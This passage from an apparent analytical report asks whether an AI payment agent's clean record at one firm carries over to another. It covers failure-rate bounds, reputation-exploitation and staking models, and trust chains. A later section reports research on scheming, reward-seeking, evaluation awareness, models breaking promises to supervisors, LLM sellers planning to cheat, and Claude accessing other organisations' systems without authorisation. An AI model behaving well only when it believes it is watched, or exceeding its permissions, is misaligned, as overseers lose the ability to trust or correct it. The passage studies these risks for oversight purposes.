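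The ratio of 1,000 to 120 can't be applied to B. It depends on having good reason to think that the new setting is no worse than the old one. In the example, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, but B's share of disputed invoices rises from 2% to 30%. The method also assumes that the car stays the same, and the method's developers leave software updates for later work. Still, even under favourable assumptions, old evidence was worth only about an eighth as much as new evidence.

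### How much agents' results vary between settings

Changing the tasks matters because agents can be much better at some than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents succeeded without human help from August to mid-October. As EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimates were 79% for jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users. At those rates, the same agents would have a combined success rate of 74% with nine monitoring jobs for every serving job, and 30% with the proportions reversed. Researchers chose which jobs to hand over, so part of the gap may reflect how ambitious their requests were.

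The same task can also be harder in a different workplace. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and gave three AI agents eight tasks based on actual events there. In some runs, an agent received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In others, it could see every file that the employee in that job could see, as many as 775. The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the full set. When they found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the loss came from failing to find it. The estimated drop of 8.7 points is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points, and on one task the agents did better with the full set.

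B may therefore need to ask who found the purchase order at A, which A's log might not show. If a clerk at A attached it to each invoice, but the agent at B has to search a shared drive for it, the log covers only the easier part of B's task. Small differences in file selection matter too. Switching from one expert's selection to another's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average.

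Vendors often tune an agent for a customer's work, and the improvement may not carry over to other work. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models in one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a search task and a simulated household, and then tested them in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. Some individual losses were much larger, such as the bigger model's drop from 28.6 to 10.3 in the web shop after training in a grid world.

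Within one environment, however, skill did carry over. After the bigger model trained only on the web shop's easy tasks, its score on the hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. This counts against treating routine and disputed invoices as wholly separate skills, as the worst-case calculation does. But the model still did worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, where it scored 88.1. Both models were also far smaller than the ones companies now use for agents.

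*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a more recent study of tuning, took agents that automated methods had improved on one benchmark, froze them, and compared them with the original agents on others. Four methods, each applied to two kinds of agent software, changed the average success rate on a second coding benchmark by between −2.4 and +3.1 points. The changes on a customer-service benchmark fell within the same range. Tuning an agent for A would therefore probably have little effect, good or bad, on its performance in B.

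Whether a good score in one setting predicts a good score in another depends on the two settings. *APTBench* (2025) finds that models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and code correlate weakly, and mostly negatively, with their scores as agents. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that its own interactive test has a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, but only 0.26 with a mathematics competition. Tasks that require an agent to learn how a system behaves by interacting with it may draw on a common skill. The choice of model probably accounts for much of what carries over. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a comparison across six benchmarks by Bandel and colleagues, in which the model explained more of the variation in results than the software built around it.

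A correlation of 0.89 would help B choose between two agents, but it wouldn't tell B how often either of them fails. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used agents' results on a subset of tasks to predict their scores on the full benchmark, for each of eight benchmarks. When the software around the model was of a kind absent from the earlier data, the best methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But their predictions of the actual scores explained 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when similar software was in the data. Even that was an easier problem than B's, because the tasks came from the same benchmark. A's log may therefore be a fair guide to which of two invoice agents B should try first, but B still has to measure the failure rate on its own invoices.

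## Why higher stakes demand more than the old record can give

Suppose B handles the same mix of invoices as A under the same rules, so the agent fails equally often at both companies, but each failure typically costs B more. A's suppliers are old partners who return an overpayment when a clerk phones them. B pays new suppliers by instant transfer, and money sent to the wrong account usually can't be recovered. The same log can then justify using the agent at A but not at B.

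### The break-even failure rate

Suppose each invoice the agent handles saves B $10 in clerical work. If a failure costs L dollars in total, including the $10 that B didn't save, the agent pays for itself as long as it fails on fewer than 10/L of the invoices. That fraction is the *break-even failure rate*. By the rule of three, B needs about 3L/10 clean cases before the upper bound on the failure rate falls that low.

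| Cost of a failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5% | 60 |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

A's 3,000 clean invoices are therefore far more than B needs if a failure costs $200, but only a fifth of what it needs if a failure costs $50,000.

B might object that the upper bound is too strict and compare average gains with average losses instead. Under a uniform prior, the mean failure rate after A's log is about 0.033%. At $50,000 per failure, B would lose about $17 per invoice on average to save $10. It would take about 5,000 clean invoices to bring the average loss down to $10. But the Jeffreys prior halves the mean, which cuts the average loss to about $8 and makes the agent look worth using. At these stakes, A's log alone doesn't determine B's decision, which also depends on what B assumed about such agents beforehand.

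### Irreversible losses and many copies

The break-even rate also assumes that B can earn back what it loses. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.01%, half the break-even rate for a $50,000 loss, and B gives it 10,000 invoices. On average, B saves $100,000 and loses $50,000. But there is a 63% chance of at least one failure, and if a single failure would bankrupt B, the favourable average doesn't protect it. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, B would need a failure rate of about 0.0005%, and it would need nearly 600,000 clean cases to show that rate by the rule of three. A log that long would almost certainly span several versions of the agent.

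If B can reverse a mistake, it can let the agent start, watch it, and stop it after the first error with little harm. Otherwise, the first error may be the one B most needed to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. B may also be able to make its own task more reversible. Holding each payment for two days before releasing it would turn some of its $50,000 losses into $200 corrections and make A's existing log more useful to B.

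Running many copies of the agent increases the possible loss again, because they share flaws. If B runs 50 copies and each sends one bad $50,000 payment before anyone intervenes, B loses $2.5 million in a morning. With a single copy, it could have stopped after the first bad payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the same problem could affect whole markets if too many agents depend on a few models. B should therefore compare the loss it can survive with what all its copies could lose before someone stops them.

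### Reputation built cheaply and spent dearly

So far, the agent has failed by accident, as often on small invoices as on large ones. We can't assume the same pattern if someone profits from a failure and can choose when it happens.

Suppose a vendor's agent correctly pays 500 invoices of $100 each, then diverts one payment of $100,000 to the vendor's own account. Its success rate is still 99.8%, but only a third of the money went where it should have. Researchers call this the value-imbalance problem, and it predates AI agents. *ReputationPro* (2013), a paper on trust in online shopping, mentions a Californian who cheated buyers out of more than $300,000. Like Chishti and colleagues, it argues against a single score for all past work. A score weighted by value would also have been perfect until the theft. The useful warning beforehand was that the agent had never handled more than $100 at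 a time.

A good record can make the final theft easier as well as larger. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace in which buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. B has the same weakness if it checks fewer payments as the agent's record grows. News of a theft also takes time to spread. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) points out that a seller that is about to leave the market anyway can use this delay to exploit its reputation fully.

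A vendor can also inflate a record without cheating anyone. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can do this by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of routine invoices right and 95% of disputed ones. With equal numbers of each, it would score about 97.5%, but declining the disputed ones would raise its score to 99.9%. B could detect this if the log included the tasks the agent refused or passed to a clerk.

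### When a good name is worth more spent than kept

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli ask when the prospect of losing a good reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. They have in mind agents whose owners nobody can easily identify or sue, as in some blockchain markets. The model has five parts:

1. The agent has a reputation level F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1.
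2. Together they attract business worth v(F, M) in each period. The paper's numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so a perfect score with almost no history attracts very little business.
3. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. It can also pay for better work, which improves its future ratings.
4. A dishonest agent takes a share θ of the business once. It then pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.
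5. Income in the next period counts for β times as much as income now. β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often.

The comparison is simplest if reputations change very slowly, because paying for better work then has almost no effect. Honest work earns f × v in every period, which is worth f × v/(1 − β) in total. Cheating earns θ × v once, plus whatever the agent can make after starting again. Both amounts grow with v, and the temptation to cheat rises with reputation when the second grows faster:

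θ(1 − β) > f

If the left side is smaller than f, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

The paper's baseline values are θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. With β = 0.9, the left side is 0.07, so temptation rises with reputation. The baseline re-entry cost is 0.05, and a new identity starts with F and M at 0.01. Under the paper's formula, an agent with these values stays honest until its reputation attracts about 45% of the most business it could get, and then it cheats. With β = 0.95, the left side falls to 0.035 and the agent never cheats.

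In the first case, B can learn very little about an agent's honesty from a clean record on small jobs. An agent that plans to cheat at the cutoff behaves perfectly below it, just like an agent that will never cheat, so more clean entries only bring the would-be cheater closer to the cutoff.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, without assuming that reputations change slowly. When new ratings had a weight of 0.1%, the cutoff nearly matched the simple formula. As they raised the weight towards 20%, the match worsened and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. They also found that cheating is generally optimal in more situations when the agent can keep its old name, with a lower score but a long history, than when it has to start over. A system in which 500 good payments dilute one theft, as in the 99.8% example, may therefore deter cheating less than one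 that forces the cheat to start over.

### What a stake adds

A *stake* is money that an agent or its owner deposits and forfeits after misconduct. Blockchain developers call the forfeiture *slashing*. In the model, the stake is a share s of the business the agent handles. It reduces the gain from cheating from θ to θ − s, but an honest agent gives up the return a that it could have earned on the deposit. Temptation now rises with reputation when

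(θ − s)(1 − β) + as > f

With β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, temptation stops rising with reputation once the stake exceeds about 14% of the business. In the slow-changing case, a stake of about 8% is enough to prevent cheating at every level of reputation, even though a cheating agent could take 70%. Such a small stake is enough because the agent would also lose its future fees.

Larger stakes also have drawbacks. If a is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for the busiest agents, though within the paper's limits it never leads an honest agent to cheat when reputations change slowly. A larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to pay for good work, because they earn less from extra business. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating.

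They assume that every cheat loses its stake. If the chance of getting caught is only d, and we ignore future fees, the stake must be at least the gain divided by d. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, estimates that output with the right format but the wrong meaning is caught 70–90% of the time if a person reviews it, 33–67% if several agents repeat the work, and close to 0% if a program only checks that the file is unaltered. Deterring a theft of $100,000 would therefore take a stake of $111,000 to $143,000 with human review and as much as $300,000 with repeated work. With only the file check, no realistic stake would be large enough.

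*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar deposit in a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In some markets, the seller could guarantee an item with an $8 deposit, which it lost if a buyer successfully challenged the item. Cheating on a guaranteed item therefore earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes. When guarantees were available, counterfeit sales fell on average from 45.8 to 14.0. But when the researchers told sellers that a price war was under way, guarantees made little difference, and counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with them and 9.8 without. Each average comes from only five runs, and the results varied widely.

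### What happens when the record can travel

Gatta and colleagues' formula shows what to expect when a record moves between companies, though they don't model that case. If the same record attracts business at two companies instead of one, demand doubles at every level of reputation. If the agent can cheat both companies before either learns that it cheated the other, the gain from cheating doubles, and so do the fees it gives up. The condition θ(1 − β) > f doesn't change. But the cost of re-entering the market stays the same, so it deters cheating less. With β = 0.9 and no stake, the agent now cheats at a reputation that attracts about 20% of the maximum business at one company, down from 45%.

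The result reverses if the second company learns about the first theft in time to protect itself. With the same numbers, the agent then never cheats, because cheating would bring it 0.7v from one company and a last fee of 0.06v from the other, while staying honest with both would be worth 1.2v.

The worst arrangement passes on praise but not complaints. The agent can then cheat A, lose A's fees and use its old references to replace A with another customer. Portability gives the agent more reason to protect its good name, but also more to gain by exploiting it. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether warnings reach the next company before the agent can get at its money. A scheme that lets vendors choose which references to show would leave out the complaints that make portability safer.

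### The cost to honest newcomers

Even if warnings spread quickly, they attach to a name, and a cheat can take a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this whitewashing harms everyone else. In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see each name's history. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good, and newcomers replace them.

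When players have permanent names, they cooperate almost all the time, because others will punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so newcomers must do worse than players with good records. Otherwise, players would gain by cheating and starting again. Friedman and Resnick call this disadvantage "paying your dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own.

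The average gain per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α). If 10% of players leave in each round, this is about 0.95, which is 5% less than with permanent names. Established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The overall loss is modest, but much of it falls on honest newcomers, whom nobody can tell apart from returning cheats.

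A long supervised trial at B, or a free first month, is a kind of dues. It costs an honest new vendor money, but a vendor that plans to disappear after each theft has to pay again each time it returns. An entry fee works the same way, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich players can exclude poor ones.

Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once within a given "arena", such as a marketplace. An intermediary enforces the limit, and encryption can prevent even the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. Anyone can still use an ordinary name, but others have good reason to distrust it. This restores nearly full cooperation in the model. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, who could otherwise create a new agent after each theft. A wider arena makes a bad reputation follow its owner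 to more places, but also makes it easier to connect activities that the owner would prefer to keep separate.

### Whose incentives these are

All these models assume a player that cares about its future income, and an AI agent may not. It doesn't keep the fees, it may stop running when the task ends, and the next copy may have no record of the last one's reputation. The operator keeps the fees, chooses the agent's instructions, decides which jobs to accept and can sell the name, so the models apply to it more directly. How well they fit depends on the operator. A start-up with two months of money left may care little about next year's fees. An established vendor with a signed contract and a known address can't abandon its identity as easily as the model assumes, because B can sue it.

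Agents given a profit motive sometimes reason like the players in these models. Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their plans in markets without guarantees. All showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 23% to behave well on cheap goods and cheat on expensive ones. The researchers had given them profit as a goal but hadn't told them to exploit the rating system.

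A falling score doesn't necessarily make an agent more honest, though. Yang and colleagues ran simulated markets in which four small or older language models wrote product listings, often with invented features. Lowering a seller's reputation after complaints reduced its sales but barely changed how much it invented. The sellers changed only when the software also followed each drop with a note telling them to reconsider whatever might have hurt their reputation and sales. When they also remembered the lesson in later rounds, the invented share of the features they added fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst offenders and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

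The goal the operator sets may matter more. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated experts who sell services that customers can't judge for themselves, as a car mechanic does. Experts with default or self-interested instructions tried to defraud customers when they could. Instructions to care about fairness or overall efficiency almost eliminated dishonesty, whereas reputation had mixed effects.

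B should therefore seek financial protection from the operator rather than rely on the agent to protect its own reputation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider deposits money in advance and users receive a payout if the agent's recorded actions break a specified promise. "Pays only suppliers on B's approved list" would suit such a scheme because anyone with the records can check it, whereas "never pays a fraudulent invoice" would be much harder to settle. The deposit would also compensate B for an honest mistake, up to its limit. It can't deter an agent from making a mistake, but it gives the operator a reason to test the agent before another mistake costs B money.

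## Agents that behave differently when they recognise the setting

A dishonest operator can wait for the right moment to cheat, but an agent's behaviour can also change without anyone planning it. Suppose the invoice agent is careful when it has reason to think someone will check its work, and less careful otherwise. A clerk at A released every payment, so A's 3,000 invoices show only the careful behaviour. B wants the agent to release payments itself, so it may be less careful there.

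In an ordinary distribution shift, the tasks differ. If B has a larger share of disputed invoices, for example, it can fill the gap by trying the agent on more of those. Here the invoices at A and B could be identical, and the difference is whether the agent believes that it is in a test, that someone is watching, or that its actions have real consequences. A supervised trial at B may not help, because an agent that recognises the trial will behave as it did at A.

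Let p_c be the agent's failure rate when it expects a check, p_u its failure rate when it doesn't, and q the share of B's invoices on which it expects none. Then:

failure rate at B = (1 − q) p_c + q p_u

A's log puts an upper bound of 0.1% on p_c, the agent's failure rate when it expects a check. If the agent expects no check on nine-tenths of B's invoices and fails on 2% of those, its failure rate at B is about 1.8%. A longer log from A would lower only the bound on p_c.

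A's log would be more useful if the agent sometimes misjudged its setting. Suppose it wrongly expected 150 of A's invoices to go unchecked and still got them all right. By the rule of three, p_u is then at most 2%. B would need to know only how many such invoices there were, but A has no record of what the agent expected.

### Habit, reward and pretence

An agent might behave well only under supervision for at least three reasons.

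An agent may have learned a habit tied to a surface cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. An invoice agent could similarly have learned to double-check bank details whenever a form has a box for the reviewer's name. If the form in the second deployment has no such box, the agent may stop double-checking, even though it has no concept of a reviewer.

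The agent may instead pursue whatever its grader rewards. A grader is whatever judges the agent's output, such as a scoring program in training, an examiner in a test or a monitor at work. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*, and distinguish it from *reward-hacking*, getting a high score by a trick such as disabling a difficult test. A model can reward-hack out of habit, and a reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as its grader rewards good work.

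The agent may instead behave well deliberately, to protect some other goal until supervision ends. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls this *scheming*, "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda". Scheming overlaps with reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, because their definition includes a model that seeks approval only as a means to something else.

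All three kinds of agent could have produced A's log. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one thing at a time and see whether the agent's conduct changes:

| The tester changes | Habit | Reward-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar cue, such as the form's layout | Conduct may change | Little change | Little change |
| The agent's belief about what its grader rewards | Little change | Conduct follows the belief | Conduct follows the belief while the grader has power over the agent |
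| The agent's belief that anyone is checking | Little change if the cue remains | Hard to predict | Conduct serves the hidden goal |

The last change would be the most informative but is the hardest to make, because a capable agent may doubt any assurance that nobody is checking. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even indirect measures of a model's beliefs, such as its written reasoning, can be validated only with data from real deployments.

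### An experiment on what the grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, describes an experiment of the second kind. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They generated a large set of fictional memos, articles and papers in which an automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
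2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that required a restricted tool, and had the model promise a supervisor not to use it.
4. They counted how often each copy broke the promise to finish the task.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts.

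The documents had to say that the grader and the leadership wanted different things. If they had described only the grader's preferences, a model that wanted to please its developers might have assumed that the developers shared them. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a trap. To check the method, they trained other models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified that party each time.

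Both copies faced the same task, so a simple habit tied to the form of the task can't easily explain the result. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from a schemer. The versions of o3 had no safety training, unlike the models that companies sell. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested.

If the invoice agent resembled the late version, its honesty at A might depend on A's reviewers valuing honest reports. B's managers might instead praise the agent for clearing the queue by Friday.

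Evidence for scheming is weaker. OpenAI and Apollo found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models, but it could have other explanations. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Recognising the test therefore probably caused some of its good behaviour, but both a reward-seeker and a schemer could behave better when they recognise a test.

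### When a model recognises a test

Some recent models almost constantly show what researchers call *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

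With a rate that high, only 40 of 1,000 transcripts would show no suspicion, which leaves testers few to compare with the rest. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, by the rule of three, its failure rate when it suspects nothing could still be as high as 7.5%. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo met this problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

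Suspecting a test isn't misconduct. An accountant who guesses that an auditor planted an odd invoice has done nothing wrong, and may still handle it like any other. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was right, and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

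A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it suggests that one update can make an agent much more sensitive to the belief that someone is measuring its behaviour.

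B therefore shouldn't reject an agent just because it sometimes wonders whether it is being tested. B would have better reason for concern if the agent behaved very differently after a hint about what the reviewer measures.

### Logs of real work

A's invoices were real, so the log is less likely than a test score to reflect behaviour the agent shows only when it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of actual tests. The model itself reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in the two groups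 of alignment tests.

If the invoice agent likewise mistook about 5% of A's invoices for tests, excluding those would leave roughly 2,840 clean invoices and raise the upper bound only from 0.100% to 0.106%. But an agent can know both that its work is real and that a clerk checks it. So although A's log is good evidence that the agent doesn't save its best behaviour for tests, it is poor evidence of what the agent does when no clerk checks its work.

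An agent can also mistake real work for a test. In an online discussion of the study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one participant says that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files make models suspect a test during real use. An unreliable connection to B's ledger might have the same effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which people had wrongly told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. B should not assume that an agent will recognise a real payment as real.

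Outsiders also have trouble getting logs of real work. OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, so the most informative evidence often stays with the company that built the model. B similarly depends on A or the vendor for logs of the agent's earlier work.

Even A's own log is only as reliable as A's monitoring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If that continues, a clean log from a newer agent will be weaker evidence than an equally long one from an older agent, unless A's monitoring improves.

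### A clean record from an agent that could do little harm

An agent can also have a clean record because it wasn't able to do much damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's report was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

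The reason for a low risk matters because harm requires both an attempt and a success:

chance of harm per task = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds

Suppose an agent tries to do something harmful on one task in 1,000, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. It causes harm once in a million tasks, so a log of 3,000 tasks will almost certainly show no harm. If a more capable successor makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, it causes harm once in 2,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one harmful act in 3,000 tasks is about 78%. Nobody could have seen this risk in the old log, because it recorded only harm and the attempts had failed.

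Wider permissions can have the same effect without any change to the model. An attempt to divert money that A's clerk would have blocked could succeed at B. B should therefore ask A for blocked and failed attempts as well as completed payments. If A logged them reliably and found none in 3,000 tasks, the rule of three would put the rate of attempts below 0.1%. That rate might still not hold at B, because an agent that could foresee an attempt failing might not make one until it had the permission.

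Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the track record of earlier Anthropic models as part of its evidence that newer ones are unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in every context. It separately assesses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and acknowledges that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

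The argument that risk is low because models have limited capability also stops holding once they become capable enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

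### When two settings are nearly the same

Many changes of version or workplace are much smaller than those in these examples. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways by having it answer messages from earlier real conversations. Their forecasts were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same in only 11 of the 20 categories, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed.

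Williams and colleagues also made useful forecasts from older public chats in another setting, dating from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. If A's upper bound were 2.44 times too low, the true limit at B would be about 0.24%, still far below the 5% break-even rate for a $200 failure. Some forecasts were much further off. From ChatGPT conversations, the researchers forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search at a rate of 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to changes in what users asked.

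These were mostly chats, and the study left out business customers, so the factors don't apply directly to payments. But the general point favours B if B keeps the same version of the agent, with the same instructions and permissions, and has its own clerk release each payment. The agent would then have few clues to tell B from A. Its good conduct should carry over as long as the clerk stays, whether that conduct comes from habit, reward-seeking or pretence.

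## What is lost when trust is passed through a third party

Even if the agent would behave at B exactly as it did at A, B will usually have only a reference from A, or a registry's rating based on A's report. B still has to decide how much to believe whoever describes A's experience.

### Doing a task and judging others

*Functional trust* is trust in someone's work, and *referral trust* is trust in someone's recommendations. A needs functional trust in the agent, but B needs referral trust in A. B may have bought steel from A for ten years without a late delivery, but it can infer almost nothing from that about whether A's clerks would notice a misread invoice.

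A recommendation may mislead even when the recommender has good judgement. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, imagines that Bob recommends his garage to Alice because the mechanic, Carol, has always given him excellent service. Carol would like to go out with Bob, so she takes special care of his car. Bob is right to trust Carol and his recommendation is honest, but Alice gets worse service than he does. A may be in Bob's position if it was the vendor's first large customer. The vendor might have had an engineer check A's invoices every evening, which it wouldn't do for its fortieth customer.

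B can be right to trust A to give an honest reference, and A can be right to trust the agent to queue A's invoices, given A's suppliers and the attention A gets from the vendor. B can still be wrong to trust the agent with its own invoices, because B's suppliers and the attention B gets from the vendor may be different.

### The argument against transitive trust

*Transitive trust* means trusting a stranger because someone you trust vouches for them. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that designers of secure systems need not treat it as automatic. If trust always passed along a chain, A could add to the list of parties that B trusts without B's consent or even knowledge, and B could no longer limit its own risks. B may still choose to trust an agent that A vouches for, but Christianson and Harbison object to a system that makes that choice for B.

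They also argue that proofs of automatic transitivity typically need unpalatable logical assumptions. Christianson's later paper takes one such proof apart. Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells Alice something. The proof then runs:

1. If Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe it, because he trusts her.
2. Alice considers Bob competent, so she accepts what he believes.
3. Alice should therefore believe Carol.

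The proof must contain a mistake, because it never uses Bob's honesty and would work just as well if he were a liar. Christianson finds the mistake with a counterexample. Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key, and in an emergency she must either publish it or destroy it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally and ends up with a false belief. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice's trust, since he never told her anything. Alice wrongly assumed that Carol's words meant the same to Bob as they did to her.

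Business references can mislead in this way without any secret code. Suppose A's contract with the vendor defines a serious error as one costing more than €10,000. When A reports "no serious errors", the vendor knows that there may have been smaller ones. If the vendor forwards only that sentence to B, B may not suspect that the agent once overpaid a supplier by €9,000.

### When a chain holds

A's word is a good reason for B to rely on the agent if A's claim has the same scope as B's decision, A judges competently and reports honestly, and the facts haven't changed since. B should assess competence and honesty separately, as Christianson does. A marketplace that earns a commission may mislead B even if it is well informed, and an honest company can still be wrong if its clerks are careless.

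B needs less trust if it can check the claim itself. In Christianson's example, the tests behind a security certificate are public, so Alice can rerun them and needn't trust whoever ran them first. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, make a similar point about tasks whose outcome a program can verify. A record that B can check, such as a bank's signed confirmation of a payment, is equally good evidence whether A or the vendor forwards it. But B can rely on A's opinion that the agent is "reliable" only as far as it trusts A. Even with checkable records, as Xia and Wang note, whoever forwards them can still withhold some.

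Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular context. That would keep the scope attached to a claim when it is passed on, but a signature can't show that A judged the agent well.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

*Subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, puts numbers on a chain of trust. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the usual conversion is:

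belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

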